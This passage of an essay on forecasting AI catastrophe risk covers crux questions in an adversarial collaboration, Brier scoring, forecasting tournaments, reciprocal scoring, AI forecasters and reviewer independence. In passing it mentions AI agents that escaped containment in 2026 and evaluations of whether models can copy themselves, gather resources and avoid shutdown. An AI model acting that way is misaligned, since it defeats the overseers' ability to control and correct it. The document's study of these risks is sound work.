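An important question can still be worthless as a crux. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a sceptic with the alias Eve gave a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. Eve's estimate of existential catastrophe was 3% whether or not such an attack happened, so the question had a value of zero as a crux.

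### Why the best shared crux closed so little of the gap

The researchers also calculated how much each question should reduce disagreement, since a crux can inform both sides without bringing them together. The best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside a laboratory. Counting its quick and longer versions together, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

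The researchers worked through the figures for one pair, with the aliases Blake and Yael:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. With that figure, the expected gap is a little under 22 points, about 1 point smaller than the current gap. By their logarithmic measure, disagreement falls by 5.35%.

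Most of this reduction would come from evaluators not finding the abilities. If they did find them, Blake's estimate would hardly change, Yael would become more worried and the gap between them would grow. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, raising their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that evaluators would find the abilities.

Yael can't expect to become less worried on average, for the reason given in the discussion of advance commitments. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5%, the two possible estimates average 22.9%. The expected gap shrinks because the calculation uses 22% instead, which gives more weight to the outcome that would reassure Yael. A shared crux therefore in effect tests whose short-term predictions are better, and it works best when the two sides disagree about how likely an event is and at least one of them would change their mind a lot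 because of it.

The AI agents that escaped containment in 2026, which Bengio described to the UN Security Council, are relevant to the third ability, but they don't settle the question because it requires an evaluator to find all three. Participants also disagreed about what finding all three would mean. Some concerned participants said it would reassure them slightly, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic said the abilities might exist only in a very weak form.

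The answers to some questions would push the groups further apart. Concerned participants would become much less worried if at least three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn more from superforecasters becoming worried. For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants expected those people to have seen good new evidence, though social pressure could produce the same answers.

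Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about existential catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that AI had become dangerously powerful. Recording these interpretations beforehand is useful even when they differ, because nobody can later claim to have held the other interpretation.

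### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average human well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI.

| Median probability of at least one of these harms | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
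| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The figures for the periods don't add up exactly to the totals because each is a separate median. Even before 2100, the concerned group's figure is less than five times the sceptics', whereas its final estimate for existential catastrophe was 167 times theirs. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how bad an outcome must be to count. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to its focus on extinction for this reason, and thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

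Timing accounts for more of the disagreement. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected physical abilities to lag behind mental ones, and some important tasks to keep requiring people.

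Forecasts for the year 3023 are close to guesswork, and the two groups could agree on 30% to 40% for entirely different reasons. But the answers show that a sceptic about extinction this century may still expect AI to do great harm. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### How far to trust the study

Each group had only 11 members, so its median was one person's answer. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to cooperate. The results therefore don't show what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe, or how a hostile pair would behave.

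Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants and some of what the sceptics read. Under the rules, a panel of its researchers would also decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had long funded AI safety work, so it was already committed to taking the risk seriously. If that commitment influenced the outcome, it should have raised the sceptics' estimates, but they hardly moved. The choice of concerned participants is a bigger worry, because different experts might have argued better or been more willing to change their minds.

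Sceptics received extra reading about the dangers of AI and could attend three question sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no similar programme on the case for scepticism, and its median member worked less than half as long. The project was therefore a better test of whether the case for concern would persuade sceptics than of the reverse. A fairer design would have given each side the same hours and let each choose the other's reading.

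The crux values depend on people knowing how they would react to future events, and they may not know. Participants considered a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%. Individual estimates in this group ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants had also often said that particular AI policies would barely affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates when governments began to pay attention.

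Even complete agreement between the groups wouldn't have shown that they were right. If one group was right at the start, any compromise would have made its estimate worse and the other group's better. A collaboration should therefore be judged partly on whose recorded predictions come true. Most of the study's questions resolve in 2030, which will give some evidence about how well each group forecasts, though a group that predicts 2030 well may not predict 2100 well.

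### Statements and debates without a joint test

A full adversarial collaboration takes a lot of time. Participants in the AI study spent roughly 1,200 hours in total, on top of the organisers' work. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* adds that both sides must want to take part, and that a decade-long dispute will need long-term funding and more than one or two experiments.

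An outsider may be able to get some of the benefit of adversarial collaboration without either side's cooperation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists about AI had said on a popular podcast, and traced where their reasoning diverged. Like Rosenberg and colleagues, it found that the two sides disagreed mainly about how AI would develop and what would cause what, and less about morals. But this kind of analysis covers only the reasons people give in public, and it doesn't commit anyone to a test.

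Opponents can also restate each other's views in public. Liv Boeree describes an "anti-debate" between Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, about whether governments should regulate advanced AI. After an ordinary debate, each had to make the best case for the other's position and attack their own, before both looked for common ground. This covers the first step of the protocol but includes no test, and a good performance may reflect debating skill more than a change of mind.

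A written joint statement could go further with little extra work. The two sides would list the evidence they both accept. Each would also give its probability for the same precisely defined outcomes and name one result that would change its estimate, and by how much. The two groups in the 2023 study could have signed a statement that AI will probably outperform people at most mental work this century and that even a 1% chance of catastrophe is serious, while giving separate estimates of 20% and 0.12% for the catastrophe itself. A government could act on the points they share without first deciding which group is right about the rest.

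## Scored forecasts and combined judgments

Two camps that sign a joint statement can each keep their own estimate for decades without penalty. Scoring their forecasts of nearer events penalizes inaccuracy. Over many questions, an author who shades a probability to alarm or reassure an audience should get a worse score than one who reports what they believe.

### Why honesty gets the best score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

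Suppose a campaigner privately believes there is a 20% chance that a developer will report a serious safety incident this year. These are the scores for three possible forecasts:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.1825 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The campaigner does best by reporting 20%. In general, someone who believes *q* and reports *r* has an expected score of:

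*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The first part depends only on how uncertain the event is. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *q* and is the same for overstating as for understating.

The penalty for misreporting a probability almost disappears when the probability is near zero. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% but reports 1% has exaggerated it tenfold, yet expects to lose only 0.00008 of a point. Much of the argument about extinction is over probabilities of this size. Prizes can also distort forecasts, because if only the top few entrants win money, an entrant may do better by gambling on extreme answers. And an author who cares more about a new law than about scoring well can accept a bad score.

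A score combines calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30 of 100 possible events happen, and three people forecast them all:

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% for every event | 0.21 |
| 60% for 40 events, of which 24 happen, and 10% for the other 60, of which 6 happen | 0.15 |
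| 90% for the same 40 events and 40% for the other 60 | 0.24 |

The forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The forecaster with the worst score makes that distinction as well as the one with the best score, but sets every probability 30 points too high. An author who is knowledgeable but committed to a position might have a similar record. Readers who could see that record would do better to subtract 30 points from the author's probabilities than to ignore them.

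Anyone judging a forecaster's record would also need to know who chose the questions. Scott Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be compared on the same questions. Otherwise, a campaigner or a developer could build a good record from easy predictions.

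Some direct evidence suggests that people forecast better when they expect to be scored. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked 1,284 people online to predict things like Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They told some that the five people with the best Brier scores would each win $100, and others that nobody would score their answers. The typical person in the scored group was more accurate by about a fifth of a standard deviation. But nobody in the experiment had a stake in the price of oil, so it shows that scoring makes people take more care, not whether scoring can overcome a prior commitment.

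### What the Good Judgment Project found

The best evidence on how to improve forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions about world events, mostly between a month and a year ahead. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

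The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some received training that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that less than an hour of this training improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each of four years. Others worked in teams, which were 23% more accurate than individuals, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). Moore, Swift and colleagues, in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, found that the volunteers were only slightly overconfident, and that training and teamwork together made them less so.

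Superforecasters were the most accurate 1.5% or so of these volunteers. Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy further. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives combined scores of 0.146 for superforecasters and 0.195 for the rest, on the tournament's version of the Brier scale.

The project also moved the combined forecast away from 50%, a step called extremising. If several people each reach 70% from different clues, someone who had all the clues would be more confident than any of them. One simple version squares the odds, which turns 70% (7 to 3) into 84% (49 to 9). Extremising makes sense only when people have different information. Squaring the odds would turn a group's 3% estimate of extinction risk into 0.1%, which would be unjustified if the members had all read the same few papers.

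AI risk differs from these questions, which the organisers chose so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. The tournament therefore gives little evidence about who can tell 0.1% from 3%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by one of the project's volunteers, also estimates that it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skill from luck. Few people who write about AI risk have a public record nearly that long.

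### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to apply these methods to catastrophic risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, and Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, describe how it worked:

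1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and could revise their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone could revise again.
4. Each merged team saw other teams' forecasts and arguments before making its final forecasts.

The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions resolving in 2024 and 2030. For questions resolving later, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also paid for persuasion, which they judged by having teammates vote on who had given the most useful explanations. Participants wrote more than five million words.

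Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the final medians for AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's summary of the results, gives the figures for all causes.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 (counted as extinction) | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
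| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The AI rows use only the experts on AI. The two groups gave almost identical answers, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which suggests that the gap doesn't come from experts exaggerating every danger. On that question both groups could start from how often such events have happened, but no such record exists for the questions on which they disagreed.

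Four months of argument made little difference. The median superforecaster initially put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.5%, and the median AI expert put it at 6%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' estimate went from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. Both estimates fell, so the experts hadn't won the superforecasters over. Ezra Karger, who led the research, told Rodriguez that the experts might have lowered their estimate because they were persuaded or because of the news.

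Some of the reasons the sides moved so little closer together were practical. Participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled waiting more than a week for replies and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. But the smaller 2023 collaboration, which had video calls and moderators, didn't bring the sides much closer either.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that bias may explain some forecasts. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This would make sense if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when their forecasts can't soon be checked. It would also make sense if they expected AI to improve exponentially, because an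 exponential curve looks almost flat at the start. A sceptic's long-term forecast of 0.0001% is just as hard to check.

Neither group was a fair sample of its profession. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, against 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and the most worried experts may have been too busy to join. These biases push in different directions, and nobody knows how large they are.

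The wording of the questions may matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the typical estimate of extinction risk about a millionfold. The odds version seems to have included examples of rare events, which may account for part of the drop. An institute staff member expected a weaker effect among experts, who had already thought about the question, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even an effect a thousand times weaker could be larger than the disagreement between the two groups.

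### What the first 38 answers showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

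| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts assigned each result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they should count for little more than a single result.

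Green technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts missed by less on AI and by more on green technology.

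The groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than choosing the best group would have. This fits the 61% reduction in error from combining British analysts' corrected answers.

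Two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the existing trend, also did well. Individual forecasters didn't beat either one. The median forecast may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but it didn't beat the trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits these methods. Still, anyone who forecasts AI progress for a risk assessment should show the trend line beside their own forecast and explain any difference.

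### Why a track record doesn't settle the long-run question

The institute also compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that more accurate forecasters didn't tend to give either higher or lower estimates. The scores therefore give readers no reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, or the reverse.

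This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure individual skill well, and Karger says that people who disagreed strongly about the risk gave surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. When both sides make similar predictions for 2024, that year's events can't favour either side. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites a review by Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

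The experts made better predictions about AI capabilities than the superforecasters did. They deserve some credit for that, since AI is the subject in dispute, but most of the disagreement about extinction is not about capabilities. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. So even if both groups agreed that such AI would arrive by 2070, the experts' estimate would still be six times the superforecasters'.

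More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if it doesn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

The institute has also planned a panel that will repeatedly ask AI experts for predictions. This should give each member a longer record, and it will show who revises their forecasts when the news is unwelcome. Karger advises people who use the tournament's estimates to run their calculations with both groups' numbers. Clancy did this when studying whether faster science does more good than harm, and the answer depended heavily on which group was right about the danger from engineered diseases. When a result depends this much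 on which group is right, it is uncertain.

### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because the answers come slowly. Their main alternative is reciprocal scoring, in which organisers split forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

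Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other could just reward a shared guess. In an example from Karger and colleagues' 2021 paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any research. But suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always researches a question properly. Then they have to do the research too, because only that person's number can win and they expect careful work to lead them to it.

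The method did well in the experiment on Covid cases and oil prices, where a third group was paid for matching a panel of superforecasters instead of the real outcomes. This group was about as accurate as the group with Brier scores, though slightly worse on a second measure that used people's whole range of forecasts. Both groups did better than people whose answers were not scored. However, the panel was accurate on such questions, so forecasts close to the panel's also tended to be close to the real outcomes.

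There is no such assurance for AI risk. Suppose the real chance of some disaster is 1%, but nearly everyone in both groups believes it is 10%. A participant who has worked out that it is 1% earns most by predicting 10%. Everyone else wins prizes too, and their close agreement looks like confirmation. Two groups of sceptics could be wrong together in the same way. The mathematical model in the 2021 paper excludes this possibility by assuming that each person's information is correct on average.

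To counter bias among peers, the paper recommends recruiting people with excellent records, but the 38 questions showed no link between good records and any particular view of the long run. Private information is also a problem, because someone who knows a fact that the other group doesn't is paid to ignore it. The paper recommends large teams, since if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of discovering the fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. That works for an obscure article but not for a developer's confidential test results, which outsiders have almost no chance of finding.

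In the 2022 tournament, participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what superforecasters and experts would estimate. The fifth of AI experts who made the best predictions had a median of 0.24% for AI extinction by 2100, against 3% for AI experts as a whole. The median was 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people, so the gap among experts is weak evidence that better judges were less worried. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts.

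Reciprocal scores are more useful for checking whether an author talks to enough people who disagree with them. A campaigner who expects the typical expert to say 30%, or a developer who expects 0.01%, probably doesn't. Their own estimate could still be right, but they have reason to look for evidence they may have missed.

### Whether an AI forecaster is impartial

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. Ben Wilson, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting website Metaculus, using questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar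 result on its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), though it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since.

Some of this skill may come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, because forecasters can see the current market price on part of that test. *The copier line* (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An AI system that mostly repeats the market adds little to a panel that already includes human forecasts. Ten systems trained on much the same text also provide fewer than ten independent opinions, so averaging or extremising their answers could produce false confidence.

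A developer's prior commitments can bias an AI system's forecasts, even though the system itself has no shares, career or old friends to lose. Training affects how a model talks about AI risk, and a company could make its model too reassuring without meaning to. The model also learned from what campaigners, sceptics and companies have written. A good record on elections and oil prices wouldn't reveal such biases, so the model's forecasts about AI, and especially about its own developer, need a separate score. Authors can add their own bias by rewording a question until they get an answer they like. To prevent this, they could publish the wording and the choice of models in advance, use models from rival developers, and report every run.

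Researchers could also test an AI forecaster for partisanship cheaply. They could repeat Murrie's experiment on it hundreds of times, telling it in half the runs that it works for an AI developer and in the other half that it works for a campaign group, and then compare the average estimates.

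## What makes a reviewer independent and how much review improves

Most forecasts about AI catastrophe won't resolve in time to correct an assessment, so readers often have to rely on a reviewer. A review is independent if the assessment's authors did not choose the reviewers, do not pay them and cannot silence them. Few reviews meet all three conditions, so readers need to know which ones a given review meets.

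### Six questions about a reviewer

Suppose three reviewers examine the same developer's risk report (all of them invented):

| Question | Consulting firm | Professor | Research charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer? | The developer | Nobody; the professor volunteered | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer | A university | A foundation |
| What may the reviewer see? | Everything | The public version | Nearly everything |
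| Who controls publication? | The developer | The professor | The charity, though the developer can remove secrets |
| Does the reviewer need repeat business? | Yes, it wants next year's contract | No | Yes, it wants access to the next model |
| Do reviewer and author share a worldview? | The firm has no settled view of AI | No, the professor campaigns for a halt to AI development | Yes, several of the charity's staff trained with the authors |

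The professor has no obligations to the developer, but has a prior commitment and can't check unpublished test results, where an author's motives matter most. The consulting firm could find a serious fault that the public never hears about. The charity takes no money from the developer, but if a harsh review would end its access to the next model, it has much the same reason to be gentle as the firm does.

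Reviewers should also see what the author has redacted. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic asked its internal reviewers and METR whether its redactions were appropriate, so readers didn't have to rely only on the company's own judgment.

Letting an author choose the reviewers is most dangerous when the author also controls which reviews are published. Suppose an honest reviewer has a 20% chance of approving a flawed report. If reviewers judge independently, a developer that can hire five of them and withhold the unfavourable reviews has a 67% chance of getting at least one approval, even if nobody lies.

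A worldview shared with the author is the hardest threat to a reviewer's independence to check for, and changing the contract doesn't remove it. A campaign group could send its report to another campaign group that works for free and publishes whatever it likes. The review would pass the tests on payment and publication, but both groups might share a disputed assumption. One remedy is for reviewers to publish their own estimates of the risk before reading the report, so that readers can see whether those estimates were already close to the author's.

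### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when clients stop choosing and paying their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many highly polluting factories had to hire a private firm to measure their pollution three times a year. An auditing firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

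The trial covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The auditors closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the furthest earned 35,000.

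The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the engineers made unannounced visits to some of those plants too, which allowed a comparison:

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, at least a third of the auditors' clean readings (28.8 out of 84.5) were false, compared with at least about one in twelve under the new one. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from recruiting better auditors.

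The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old one. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also affect the estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped.

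Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, so their trial shows the effect of the whole package but not what random assignment or central payment would achieve alone. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, an auditor who faces rechecks but still needs the plant to rehire them can profit from a reputation for leniency. Weaker, non-experimental evidence supports the accuracy payments, since reported pollution in the new system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the payments began. There are also tentative signs that rechecks helped by themselves.

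AI regulators could copy much of the design. An outside laboratory could rerun a random fifth of a developer's safety tests, or regrade a fifth of its transcripts, and reviewers could earn more when their results matched the laboratory's. But this works only for things that someone can measure again, and no one can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe.

The Gujarat auditors seem to have made up many of their numbers, whereas committed authors usually believe what they write. So the trial is better evidence that incentives can reduce dishonesty than that they can reduce motivated reasoning. In Murrie's experiment, forensic experts leaned towards the side they thought had hired them. This suggests that randomly assigning reviewers to a neutral employer might reduce honest bias too, but nobody has shown this for AI risk.

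### Planted errors and second opinions

A reviewer with no stake in a paper can still miss mistakes. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers had planted nine major methodological errors in each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of them in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject a paper spotted it.

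Training reviewers helped only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, cites one in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors and untrained ones found 2.7. Cochrane's 2007 review, *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*, found little evidence in 28 studies that peer review ensures quality. According to the review, this isn't evidence that peer review fails, because hardly anyone had tested the central question well. Two of the studies suggested that peer review makes papers more readable and improves the general quality of reporting.

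Adding reviewers should help more than training them. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, as with the first *BMJ* paper, three reviewers would find about 64% of the errors and nine would find about 95%, assuming they miss errors independently. Reviewers who share a worldview tend to miss the same errors, so a third reviewer from the same circle would add less than in this calculation.

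Reviewers also disagree about the overall verdict. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, which Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran on 170 papers when they chaired the conference in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 repeat, which covered 882 papers.

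In 2021, the committees reached different decisions on 23% of the papers. Each accepted about 22.7%, so if they had chosen at random they would have disagreed on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

The committees agreed even less about which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The overlap expected by chance was less than one paper, so the reviewers were noticing something real, but each committee missed most of the papers that worried the other. An AI risk report requires similar judgments about what deserves concern, so one favourable review is weak evidence that a second reviewer would agree.

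Planted errors can also show how thorough a review was. Suppose a colleague secretly adds ten errors to a draft risk report, and a reviewer finds three of them along with six genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer catches about 30% of both, so the draft probably contained about 20 genuine errors, of which about 14 remain. The estimate is rough with numbers this small, but it is more informative than a statement that somebody reviewed the report. The colleague must remove the planted errors before publication.

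### Disclosing an interest

Adding a sentence that declares a conflict of interest takes far less work than changing who chooses and pays a reviewer. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies rely on disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice worse. They asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds. Advisers had examined the jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate, and others if it was too high. Cain's dissertation gives the averages for six jars, which held $18.16 on average:

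| | Paid for accuracy | Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Student's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of student's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but students discounted it by only about $2.50 more. Their estimates were also more scattered, so the typical error grew even though the average estimate happened to be almost exactly right. The results are harder to interpret because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes pushed students towards the truth.

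Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after giving a warning because they feel entitled to push harder, or because they expect their advice to be discounted and want to compensate. A campaign group that states its mission on the first page, or a developer that admits its commercial interest there, could exaggerate for either reason.

Warning readers about a biased source doesn't necessarily stop its numbers from influencing them. In another experiment in the dissertation, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Telling them that the suggestion came from someone trying to mislead them in a particular direction didn't significantly reduce its influence. A reader who sees a campaigner's estimate of 30% or a developer's estimate of 0.01% may keep their own estimate close to it while believing they have allowed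 for its source.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes later experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect, when clients could punish them, or when professional norms put the client first. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Real advisers can usually say that they believed their advice, and often they did believe it. Cain was defending his own earlier finding, but the reply applies well to AI risk, because nobody can show that an author who wrote "very low" knew the risk was high.

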